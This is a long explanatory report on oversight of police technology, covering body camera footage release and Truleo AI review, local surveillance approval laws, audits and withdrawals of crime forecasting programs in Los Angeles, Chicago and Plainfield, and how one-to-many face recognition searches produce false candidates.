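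This is only partly use drift, since supporters of cameras had promised better evidence as well as accountability. The evidence can also help defendants. MIT Technology Review describes a defense lawyer who used transcription software to go through footage. She then asked the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge did, ruling that an investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defense. But footage can help a defendant like this only if the lawyer has it and has the time or software to search it.

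Police departments usually control which footage the public sees. ProPublica examined 79 police killings that body cameras captured in June 2022. When it published its findings, footage from 42 percent of the killings was public (The Marshall Project, 2023). Some departments had also withheld footage from the agencies that investigate misconduct. Philadelphia signed a $12.5 million camera contract in 2017, and its police killed at least 27 people over roughly the next six years. The public saw body camera video in two of those cases (The Current, 2024).

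Release rules can change this. California requires departments to release footage of critical incidents within 45 days, and Seattle's police policy sets a limit of 72 hours, according to ProPublica. Even then, police often choose the clips and add their own introduction. If a department refuses to release footage, people may have to sue. In July 2026 a judge ordered Vallejo, California, to release video of a police shooting after The Vallejo Sun took the city to court.

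### What cameras have helped prove

Cameras have nevertheless produced evidence that officers' written reports alone probably would not have. For the Los Angeles gang unit audit, the inspector general's staff searched more than 10,000 body and dashboard camera videos and found six stops that officers had never reported. They also found that officers had failed to get consent in about 20 percent of encounters, and that about 83 percent of the photographs officers took of people broke the rules. A police captain told the commission that the department had upheld 28 complaints against gang officers in 2023 for breaking rules on cameras and searches.

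Footage can also settle disputes about what happened, which helps officers facing false complaints and people making true ones. During Chicago's first camera pilot in 2015, misconduct complaints in the district fell by 26 percent on shifts with cameras. Fewer complaints could mean that officers behaved better, that people made fewer false claims, or that people thought complaining was pointless. Lum and colleagues could not tell how or why cameras reduce complaints. In Washington, Yokum and colleagues also counted how many complaints investigators upheld, rejected or could not resolve, and found no significant effect from cameras.

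### Software that reviews the footage

People cannot watch all the footage, so some departments have bought software to review it. Truleo, a Chicago company, transcribes the audio and flags behavior that supervisors select, such as swearing, interrupting people or using force. Police in Paterson, New Jersey, planned to use it to review all of their footage for about $50,000 a year. The software removes much of the work of selecting and watching videos, but supervisors still have to decide how to respond to the flags.

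Seattle police found Truleo's software for analyzing body camera footage promising and renewed a two-year, $400,000 contract on January 15, 2023, but canceled it on February 7, according to The Spokesman-Review. Between those dates, a body camera recorded a police union official mocking the death of a student whom another officer had hit with his car. Open Vallejo (2023) obtained records showing that a union official implicated in the scandal was involved in canceling the contract days later. The timing is suspicious but does not prove the recording was the reason. The department attributed the cancellation to the reaction to news coverage, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). The union had complained that officers weren't told about the software, and both the union and the ACLU of Washington had raised privacy concerns.

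Vallejo's police chief also ended a Truleo contract under union pressure. Truleo's co-founder told Open Vallejo that the two departments had failed to explain the software's benefits to their unions. That may be true, and it shows that whether this kind of oversight survives can depend heavily on the consent of the people being checked.

Aurora, Colorado, let its one-year, $250,000 contract for AI review of body-camera footage lapse before the results of a trial were available. In the trial, inappropriate language, including profanity, insults and threats, fell by 57 percent among 220 officers over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*.

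*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomized trials in two large agencies, one of them probably Aurora. One agency was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to make reforms, and its officers had fewer interactions that the researchers classed as substandard. The other had no outside oversight, and its officers had more interactions classed as highly professional. The researchers think that oversight and other local conditions shaped the effects, but with only two agencies, it is hard to separate the effect of oversight from that of other differences between them.

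A smaller trial, in two Arizona police departments, gave less clear results. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers whose footage went through Truleo were more likely to get high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Force fell significantly in one department. Testing many outcomes raises the odds of finding an effect by luck, and the combined result for the two departments depended on how the analysis corrected for this. The professionalism ratings came from Truleo, so officers could have improved their scores by learning what the software rates highly. Changes in force are more informative because they do not depend on the software's ratings.

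Outsiders rarely learn what the software finds. Truleo's co-founder told ProPublica that the vast majority of its police customers would not publish the results because of pressure from unions and their own management. Alameda, California, did allow some findings to become public. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing of the software's claimed benefits, continuing public input, and democratic approval before police use it.

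## Local surveillance laws, 2016–2026: approval before purchase

The public knew that police had body cameras, but police acquired some other tools without telling city councils, judges or defense lawyers. Partly in response, some cities and counties began to require approval before police buy surveillance technology. Santa Clara County, California, passed the first of these laws in June 2016, and the Wisconsin Examiner has since counted 24 cities and municipalities with one.

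### Deals the usual overseers missed

A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after one model, imitates a cell tower so police can locate a particular phone. State and local police had to sign a nondisclosure agreement with the FBI before using one. MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last* reports that the full text became public only after the New York Civil Liberties Union won a lawsuit over the Erie County sheriff's copy. Under the agreement, police needed the FBI's written approval to tell a court anything about the device beyond the evidence it produced, even when applying for a warrant. The FBI could also ask prosecutors to drop a case to keep details about the device secret.

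In Baltimore, the agreement kept judges from knowing what they were approving. Police looking for a suspect named Andrews got a court order for a pen register, which records information such as the numbers a phone dials. They then used a simulator to find his phone in real time. In *State v. Andrews* (2016), a Maryland appeals court held that police need a warrant to use a simulator this way, and that a judge cannot decide whether a search is reasonable without knowing how the search works. Defense lawyers also lacked information, because Baltimore officers took the agreement as an instruction to withhold evidence and ignore subpoenas, according to PBS's *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy*.

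In February 2015, Santa Clara County's supervisors approved more than $500,000 in federal grant money for a simulator their sheriff planned to buy, though they knew little about it. Supervisor Joe Simitian objected that the sheriff did not know the specifications, had not seen a demonstration and had no policy for using it (Cagle, 2015). The county dropped the purchase that May because it could not agree on contract terms with the manufacturer, Harris (Ozer, 2015). A year later, the supervisors voted 5–0 for an ordinance that Simitian had championed (Palo Alto Online, 2016).

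The New Orleans city council missed a major police program partly because it was free. In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement giving the city free use of software from Palantir, a data-mining company. Police used it to connect people through arrest records, field interviews and social media, and drew up a list of about 3,900 people at high risk of being involved in gun violence. Because the deal counted as philanthropy, it never went through public procurement or appeared as a line in the budget. Type Investigations (2018) found that the council's president and the chair of its criminal justice committee had never heard of it. Neither had two researchers who had evaluated the violence reduction strategy the software supported. Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement.

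Palantir and city officials occasionally mentioned the program publicly, and an ACLU writer had heard a presentation about it at a conference. But council members have little time to follow data conferences, and no rule required anyone to bring the program to them.

### The model law

Many of the local laws share features with a model bill from the ACLU. The 2024 version, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, works as follows:

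1. A department must get the council's approval before it seeks a grant, accepts a donation, buys or borrows a tool, uses an existing tool for a new purpose, or agrees to share its data.
2. The department writes an impact report explaining how the tool works, what it is for, where police will use it, what it costs, how it could harm civil rights and how the department will prevent that.
3. It also writes a use policy. This lists permitted and prohibited uses, how long the department keeps data, who else may see it, and who checks that officers follow the policy.
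4. Both documents go online at least 21 days before a public hearing.
5. The council votes. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no group will bear a disproportionate burden.
6. Every year, the department reports on use, data sharing, complaints, violations and costs. The council must then decide whether the tool still meets the standard for approval. If it doesn't, the council must end its use or change the policy.
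7. Anyone can sue over a violation, and courts can exclude evidence that police gathered illegally. A knowing violation is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $2,500. Nondisclosure agreements that conflict with the law are void.

The first step would have covered Palantir's free software, since the bill applies to borrowed and donated tools. But it might have been hard to apply in New Orleans, where the council had no authority to approve police contracts. The last step addresses the FBI agreements, but it is weak in many cities' laws. According to a study of 14 local laws, summarized in Lawfare, the laws are promising, but cities could do more to stop vendors from using nondisclosure agreements to avoid scrutiny.

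### Who can stop a purchase

Cities adapted the model in ways that changed who has the final say.

| City | Who reviews the tool | Who can refuse it under the law | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | A privacy commission, which advises | City council | Some uses banned outright since 2021 |
| San Diego | A privacy board, which advises | City council | Local officers on federal task forces |
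| San Francisco | A committee of city officials, which advises | Board of Supervisors | Sheriff and district attorney; since 2024, many police tools |
| New York | An inspector general, after the fact | Nobody outside the police | No vote required for any tool |

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2015 and adopted its ordinance in 2018. The commission reviews each proposed policy before the council votes. In 2021 the council clarified when staff must go to the commission and banned the city from using predictive policing and biometric surveillance, including face recognition (City of Oakland, 2021).

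After the dispute over its streetlight cameras, San Diego modeled its surveillance law on those of Oakland and San Francisco. The council's first vote was unanimous, but in January 2022 the law still needed a second vote while the city negotiated with its unions. The law exempts officers on federal task forces, which leaves a gap in oversight of joint local and federal surveillance. The Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group, attributes the exemption to police pressure. Quinlan reported in StateScoop that the council heard San Diego had far more existing technology to review than Oakland or San Francisco.

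New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, requires the police department (NYPD) to publish a policy on the use and impact of each surveillance technology. The inspector general for the NYPD audits compliance every year. The city council can use its ordinary powers over budgets and legislation, but the act does not give it a vote on purchases.

### Late policies and thin reports

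San Francisco has the most thorough public audit of a surveillance ordinance. Its 2019 law gave departments until December of that year to propose policies for tools they already had. The Board of Supervisors did not adopt its first policy until July 2021. The San Francisco Controller's Office (2025) reported in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* that the board had adopted 53 policies by August 2024, but 31 older tools still had none, including 22 that belonged to the police.

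Missing the deadline had little practical effect on the police, because San Francisco lets departments keep using older tools until the board approves or rejects a policy. A department that never submits a policy can keep its tools indefinitely unless someone sues, as the advocacy group Secure Justice did in July 2024. Under the ACLU's model, by contrast, a department must stop using an older tool if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the proposal.

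The auditors also checked annual reports on one tool from each of 12 departments. All the reports were on time, but some contained almost no information. In its report on drones, the fire department stated that it had followed the policy but not what it had used the drones for. The police report on gunshot detection gave the number of alerts but not how many were correct, which San Jose's equivalent report included. The auditors did not pick the departments at random, so their findings cannot show how common such reports are across the city.

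Nobody was responsible for checking all this. The city provided no extra money to carry out the law and assigned one full-time employee to administer it. San Jose, by contrast, had a privacy and AI team of four full-time employees and one part-time employee, and its privacy office checked access logs to see whether police were following their policies.

Oakland's commission had expertise but sometimes lacked records. In May 2021 a council committee ordered police to give the commission reports and audits on license plate readers. By August police still had not produced everything, according to The Oaklandside (2021). The reports the commission does receive can be out of date. Its agenda packet for November 2025 included a police report covering 2024 on a records search system, so even the latest figures were more than ten months old.

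### New York's broad categories

The NYPD initially published 36 policies. In 2021, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against police surveillance, found that they contained errors and a lot of boilerplate. A more lasting problem was that one policy could cover many tools, so the department could add a new device to an old category without explaining it separately.

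The inspector general examined five technologies that the NYPD introduced in 2023 and found that the department had not written a new policy for any of them. The NYPD had put Digidog, a remote-controlled robot, under an existing policy, but the inspector general considered it different enough to need its own. The other four were a security robot, a GPS tracker, a mobile fingerprint checker and an augmented reality app. The inspector general accepted that these four were extensions of existing technologies, but found that the NYPD's additions to the old policies left out required information.

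The inspector general could recommend changes but not order them. In January 2025 Jocelyn Strauber, head of the city's Department of Investigation, told the council that the NYPD often rejected recommendations that went beyond what the POST Act required (citymeetings.nyc, 2025). That May, the council amended the act to require a policy for every new and distinct technology. By February 2026, the NYPD had rewritten all its policies and carried out several recommendations it had previously rejected, including writing separate policies for individual technologies, according to *OIG-NYPD Issues Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2026).

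The inspector general's findings seem to have had the most effect once the council made them law, but the improvements are mainly in what the department discloses. The NYPD still rejects recommendations to track whether officers use the tools as the policies describe and to give the inspector general vendors' contract terms on data access and retention. *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (Sussman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the city had still not appointed a new permanent inspector general.

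### The police case: delay, cost and exposure

San Francisco's record supports some of the complaints about delay and cost. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same approval process as a drone capable of face recognition. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which exempted body cameras, fixed public cameras and drones used in vehicle chases from that process. It also let police try other new technology for a year before submitting a policy, then keep using it until the board decides, so the board now votes after officers have started to rely on the technology.

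San Jose's privacy office can approve low-risk uses itself, and only high-risk ones go to the city council. This saves time without giving police a general exemption. In San Francisco, the Controller's Office recommended a similar approach, but the Board of Supervisors disagreed, arguing that treating every tool as risky kept the process consistent.

Santa Clara County's experience also suggests that the burden is manageable. By 2022 its policies covered more than 130 types of technology, and no department had formally asked for an exemption or more staff, according to a 2022 memo, *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*. However, the memo was written to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar law, and departments may have absorbed the burden without complaining formally.

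The concern about exposing police methods is harder to test. San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff have together exempted 48 technologies by certifying that disclosure could help criminals avoid detection. Disclosing technical details could plausibly do that, but an agency can publish who may search a database and how long data stays there without explaining how to evade it. The Controller's Office suggested keeping sensitive parts confidential while requiring policies and reports. Baltimore shows the danger of a broader exemption, because secrecy there also kept information from the judges who were supposed to authorize the searches.

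### The critics' case: approval as legitimacy

Some opponents of police surveillance worry that these laws make purchases look legitimate without preventing many of them. California's experience supports this concern. Across the seven California jurisdictions with such laws by January 2022, governing bodies had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using existing equipment, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*. The memo also reports that the police chief in Davis said the council had approved most of his department's requests and that he saw disclosure as the real goal.

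However, counting refusals misses some of the laws' effect. Police may not propose a tool they expect the council to reject, and several proposals went back to staff for more work. The memo also reports that public review usually led to several amendments before approval, but not how much those amendments changed what police could do. In Oakland, a later contract with Flock passed 7–1 only after significant amendments.

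The memo also presents the absence of disciplinary action as a sign that staff followed the rules, but it could instead mean that nobody was checking. San Francisco's auditors found that the city might never learn of some violations because it relied on departments to report complaints against themselves.

Even a careful review can be too narrow. In March 2026, Berkeley's council was due to vote on fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones from Flock, which already supplied the city's plate readers. The city had assessed each program separately, but not what police could do with them combined on one platform. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), the civilian board reviewing the proposals, told the council that it had received the contract covering all of them less than 27 hours before its meeting. It found that Flock could upgrade the platform without the city's consent, and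 that the city could not end the contract early just because it changed its mind. The board asked the council to delay the vote, because the city would have the most bargaining power before it signed.

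## Crime forecasting, 2018–2026: audits, withdrawals and replacements

Police in Los Angeles and Chicago had already been forecasting crime for several years when Santa Clara County passed the first local surveillance law in 2016. Inspectors general later audited both cities' programs, and the two departments shut them down between April 2019 and April 2020, partly because of the audits and partly for financial reasons.

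### What Los Angeles could not measure

In May 2018 the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, an activist group, published a report criticizing the Los Angeles police department's crime forecasting and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. That August the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian panel that oversees the department, ordered an audit. It covered PredPol, which marked boxes on a map, and LASER, which combined a list of "chronic offenders" with hot spots that analysts drew around gun crime.

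In the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general, Mark Smith, could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime, partly because the department did not know how long its officers had spent in the boxes. Its two systems for measuring this disagreed. The department's main dashboard relied on officers to log in when they entered a box and log out when they left, while PredPol's own system used GPS signals from patrol cars. For the Devonshire area in 2018, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours and PredPol's system showed 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373.

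The GPS records also had problems. In January 2019 they showed 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, but about 74 percent lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The box with the most visits contained a police facility. The records listed five visits of more than ten hours, but the officers' logs showed that they were working elsewhere during that time.

Even with accurate records, the department could not have told whether PredPol reduced crime, because it had nothing to compare the results with. The dashboard showed that time in the boxes rose by 41 percent from 2017 to 2018 while vehicle crime fell by 3 percent, but vehicle crime might have fallen anyway. The trial that ended in 2013 had avoided this problem by choosing each day's map at random. By 2018 PredPol was available across the whole city, so there were no areas without it to use for comparison.

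The figures for LASER's hot spots were no clearer. Just over half of the 138,498 hours that police cars spent there in 2018 came from empty parked cars. The department counted these on purpose, since a parked police car may deter crime. But three of the hot spots included police facilities, and cars parked at those facilities may have accounted for up to a third of all the hours. Crime also did not change consistently with patrol time. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23 percent higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2 percent lower. In the fourth quarter, patrol time was 17 percent lower and violent crime fell by 9 percent.

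### How police chose "chronic offenders"

Under LASER, each police area had to keep a list of at least 12 people with the highest scores on a points system. Smith's staff visited eight areas and found that they ran the program very differently. Five took informal suggestions from officers, and two did not use the points at all. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the program was meant for violent and gun crime. Four sent letters telling people that police had identified them. Two areas did nothing further about the people on their lists, while another had patrol officers try to contact theirs every day.

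The inspector general acknowledged that some of these changes had good reasons. A few areas, for example, had stopped circulating bulletins about people on the list because residents objected. But with this much variation, nobody could evaluate LASER as a single program, and a person's chance of being listed depended heavily on where they lived. The minimum of 12 names may have made this worse, since a quiet area had to fill its list with less dangerous people. Smith recommended dropping any such minimum.

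The best-known finding is that 44 percent "of those with detailed point calculations" had zero or one arrest for a violent crime. Only 255 of the 637 people in the database had detailed calculations, so the figure refers to 112 people. Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools* incorrectly applied the 44 percent to everyone in the database.

The figure is rough even for those 255 people, because the inspector general's staff calculated arrests by dividing points by five. From 2017, police gave five points for each violent arrest in the previous two years, which leaves out older arrests. Under the original rules, anyone with a violent record got five points in total, so a person scored that way with ten violent arrests would be counted as having one. Still, a program aimed at the most violent repeat offenders should not have had so many people with so little recent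 violence on file.

The database also did not record when police had added someone to the active list or removed them, so Smith could not tell how long anyone had been listed as a "chronic offender." It had no field for race, so his staff had to look this up. They read 2,250 entries about stops, arrests and other events, and could not tell whether about half of them were related to LASER. They also asked for the bulletins on 101 people and received none for 42 of them, partly because the department had no rule about keeping bulletins.

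These gaps make it hard to know how much harm the list did. Most people on it had few recorded contacts with police, and officers who went looking for someone usually reported that they could not find the person. The inspector general concluded that the direct effect on most people appeared limited. Jamie Garcia, a coalition organizer, told MuckRock that the review had ignored the program's effect on civil and human rights. The department's written guidance gives some support to that concern. It advised that stops of people on the list should be legal "in many situations," and the inspector general pointed out that every stop must be legal.

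### The end of LASER and PredPol

The Los Angeles Police Department stopped using the list in August 2018, but the public did not find out until March 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The coalition whose request had led to the review did not know either.

In April 2019 the chief, Michel Moore, told the commission that he would end the list permanently. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department didn't also pause PredPol until someone had evaluated it. Moore replied that dropping PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. He also credited the data programs with the lowest crime rates in years, although the inspector general had just warned against drawing strong conclusions from the department's figures. The day after the meeting, the department ended the rest of LASER, including its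 hot spots, and a spokesman said the data "was inconsistent."

The department kept using PredPol for another year. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019) reported that in October 2019 the department announced a manual, regular reports, consultation with community groups and a new unit to oversee its data programs. Officers would no longer log their time in the boxes by hand. The commission approved the changes 3–0 without the public present, after police had cleared protesters from the room. One commissioner had recused herself because her nonprofit had accepted $7,500 from PredPol's vendor in 2014, when the company wanted to expand within the department. She said she had taken the money at the mayor's request, but she had not disclosed it at earlier meetings.

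Moore ended the LAPD's use of PredPol on April 15, 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, he blamed the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. He cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars," according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Hamid Khan of the coalition said the real cause was the group's organizing.

Both explanations may be partly right. The department was getting PredPol for free in 2019, when the inspector general reviewed it at activists' request and could not say whether it worked. After such a review, a chief who has to start paying for the program will struggle to defend it. But by giving cost as the reason, the department avoided saying whether PredPol had failed. In both cases police leaders decided to stop, without an order from the commission.

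### Chicago's list

In Chicago, the audit came out after the program had ended. The Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) was a letter to the interim superintendent, Charlie Beck, who had promoted forecasting in Los Angeles a decade earlier.

In 2013 the program gave district commanders 426 names, but by July 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a risk score. The department scored everyone its officers had arrested in the past four years, including for minor, nonviolent offenses. The model was intended partly to find future victims, but the department did not score people who had been shot and never arrested, because it assigned identification numbers only to people it had arrested.

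The scores were also out of date, because the department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. An arrest could raise a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted the person. A high score could lead to an official warning, after which the person might face harsher charges if later arrested.

Some police misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but in the department's data 16 percent were confirmed gang members. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and nobody monitored how officers used them.

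The county sheriff's office had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received them too. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Senior police staff nevertheless told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, so an auditor who relied only on interviews with the department would have missed this sharing.

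When RAND's evaluation of the first version came out, the department announced that it was already using the fifth, so the evaluation had little chance to influence the program. If a model is revised often, the version an outside study tested may have been replaced by the time the study appears. The remedy is to test each major version before police use it, or at least while they are using it.

Chicago's program ended on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. The grants had totaled $3.8 million, and as late as January 2019 the police department had no plan for continuing without them. The department also had not obtained the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, whose researchers built it and calculated the scores.

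The inspector general advised the department to delete the scores from its databases, remove references to them from its orders, tell commanders that the program was over and make sure other agencies no longer had access. If the department had only switched off the software, officers could have continued to act on old scores that nobody was correcting.

### Checking the predictions in Plainfield

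Neither inspector general tested whether the forecasts came true. Journalists did for PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. That year, Gizmodo and The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, used predictions the company had left on an unprotected server. They found that the software disproportionately sent police to low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods in 38 jurisdictions.

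Checking accuracy was harder, because if officers visit a box and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. The journalists needed to know which boxes police had visited, and only Plainfield, New Jersey, gave them enough data. Its records showed patrols in just 129 of the 23,760 boxes that the software produced between February 25 and December 18, 2018. Police said even those visits were coincidences, because they had never used the software to direct patrols. Plainfield suited the test unusually well because patrols could have prevented crime in so few of the boxes.

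The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded the 129 visited boxes, leaving 23,631 predictions. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported the right type of crime in the right place during the right police shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. To allow for imprecise addresses, it enlarged the boxes from about 500 feet on a side to 600, a change that favored the software.

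Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below half a percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722 predictions) and 0.1 percent for burglary. Including the visited boxes made no significant difference.

These rates make the software look worse than it was, because it marked 80 boxes a day in a city with only about one crime a day of the types it predicted. Even if it had anticipated all 336 of those crimes, with one box for each, its success rate would have been only 1.4 percent. It actually anticipated 34 of them, or 10 percent. That share is close to the software's result in Maidstone in the Kent trial, although Plainfield's boxes probably covered a larger share of the land.

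For a police officer, however, the success rate matters more. An officer who followed the map in Plainfield would have visited more than 200 boxes for every one where a predicted crime took place. Those visits take time and can do harm. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, told The Markup that "bad things could happen" when police go where there is no crime.

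The result covers only one small city, and some predictions may have matched unreported crimes. The Markup called the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not compare the boxes with randomly placed ones or with an analyst's choices. Geolitica did not respond to the findings or to repeated requests for comment.

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of Geolitica's software and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino said he didn't believe the department had used it "that often, if at all," and that this was why the department got rid of it. Geolitica's website still quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes the software marked.

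### Why governments withdraw

Other governments have abandoned automated systems for a wider range of reasons. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study published with the charity Carnegie UK, identified 61 systems that governments in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had canceled, paused or banned. About half were in policing and law. The others did work such as detecting benefit fraud or assessing risks to children. The researchers counted every factor that contributed to each decision, so one system can appear in several rows.

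| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
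| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor in decisions to stop these systems, an encouraging sign that governments drop tools that don't work. But 31 of the 61 systems were already in use when governments stopped them. Of those, 17 had attracted critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Officials may have doubted these systems for some time before outside pressure led them to act.

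The study has no category for cost, the reason Los Angeles gave for ending PredPol. Its sample probably also exaggerates the role of protest and the press, because Redden and colleagues found their cases through news coverage, public documents and experts. A department like Plainfield's, which lost interest and let its subscription lapse, would be easy to miss.

An agency can also have a system reviewed before deciding whether to adopt it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside reviewers to assess the forecasting system PRECOBS during a police trial, and used their findings in deciding not to adopt it. This is closer to real oversight than the review in Los Angeles, which came more than seven years after police there began using their forecasting software.

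City councils went further in nine of the study's legal cases, banning face recognition or predictive policing after years of campaigning. Oakland's 2021 ban covers both. A ban is harder to reverse than a chief's memo, because police need another council vote before they can start again. But a ban has to define predictive policing. A definition that is too broad may prohibit an ordinary map of last month's burglaries, and one that is too narrow lets a vendor offer much the same service under another name.

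### What replaced the programs

Police in Los Angeles and Chicago gave up particular products but continued much of the work those products had supported. Courthouse News reported that after ending the list, Los Angeles officers would go back to tracking parolees and people recently released from jail. Moore also wanted to keep analyzing hot spots in some form. Chicago kept the program in which officers warned people they considered at risk and offered them social services, but it stopped using scores to choose those people.

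Replacing forecasting software with these methods isn't necessarily evasion, because hot spots policing has a better record than the software, and parole gives police a clearer reason to check on someone than a points total does. But the old problems can return if nobody records whom officers choose and why.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had less need for the code because it had bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018.

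Before it closed, Geolitica had begun to play down prediction. In 2022 it offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automatic daily guidance on where to patrol. The other two mapped where officers had been and let the department choose its own patrol locations. San Ramon bought the cheapest. Software that records patrols could help supervisors and auditors, since the Los Angeles review had failed because such records were poor. But when forecasting is an optional feature of a larger product, a department can add it by upgrading its subscription, and a council may not recognize the upgrade as a new technology.

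Forecasts can also be used outside policing. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis that combined crime records with land-use data found that many aggravated assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organization used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. A wrong forecast does less harm when it leads to a street light or a new building than when it leads to a police stop.

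### Forecasting in Britain

British police have continued to use forecasting widely. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK reported that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of the country's total, used systems that try to predict crime. These included London's Metropolitan Police and the West Midlands and Essex forces. Thirty-two of the 33 used predictions or risk profiles of places, according to Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech*.

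Amnesty argues that these systems amount to racial profiling because they learn from police data that already reflects discrimination, and it wants the government to ban them. The risk of feedback loops makes this a serious concern. But the count of forces using these systems covers a range of tools, and it does not measure how strongly each tool affects patrols or whether any of them reduces crime.

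The British government worries that police adopt technology too slowly, and its white paper on police reform proposed that a new National Police Service buy technology centrally so that forces can deploy it faster. Police are also working with Palantir, which supplied software for Los Angeles's LASER program, on tools to share intelligence between forces and analyze data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

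Central buying could make oversight easier, because one body could demand evidence before any force received a tool. But it could also spread an untested tool across the country in a single purchase. On November 25, 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into the proposals and whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee has not yet reported any findings on forecasting.

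## Face recognition, 2016–2026: human review as the safeguard

Face recognition gives an investigator the name of a possible suspect, while a crime forecast gives police a place to patrol or a list of people to watch. A face recognition error can therefore lead directly to the arrest of an innocent person. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology estimated that by 2016 police could search photos of about half of American adults, with many of the photos taken for driver's licenses.

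Police promised human review as the safeguard, a rule that a person must check a system's output before anyone acts on it. Under most policies, a match is only a lead. An examiner looks at the photos, and an investigator must then find other evidence before making an arrest.

### How a face search works

Unlocking a phone with a face is a one-to-one comparison, because the phone only has to decide whether the person holding it is its owner. Police usually run a one-to-many search, which compares one photo with every photo in a gallery:

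1. An investigator uploads a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image.
2. The software turns the face into a template, a long list of numbers. Two photos of the same person should produce similar lists.
3. It compares this template with the template of every photo in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If the agency has set a threshold, the software discards every photo that scores below it.
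5. It shows the remaining photos as candidates, ranked by score.
6. An examiner picks one candidate or none.

A high score means that the software rates two photos as very similar. It isn't the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many other people's photos the software compared.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Multiplying it by the number of people in the gallery gives the average number of false candidates per search. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a gallery of more than 250,000 mug shots in the St. Louis area. The table uses that size and a larger one, with made-up false match rates.

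| People in gallery | False match rate | False candidates per search |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.25 |
| 250,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

For the first row, suppose police run 100 searches. The person they want is in the gallery in 50 of those searches, and the software finds that person in 45. It also returns about 25 innocent people across the 100 searches. So about 25 of the 70 candidates, or 36 percent, are the wrong person, even though the software makes only one false match per million comparisons.

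If the person police want is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. Some systems make this worse by always returning a fixed number of faces, however poor the resemblance. An investigator can't tell from the list whether the right person is on it. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but also more likely to include a stranger who looks very much like him.

False match rates also vary between groups. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as it did white men. A rate 100 times that in the first row of the table would mean 25 false candidates per search instead of one in every four searches. The tests used good photographs, but stills from security cameras are often much worse.

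### The arrest of Robert Williams

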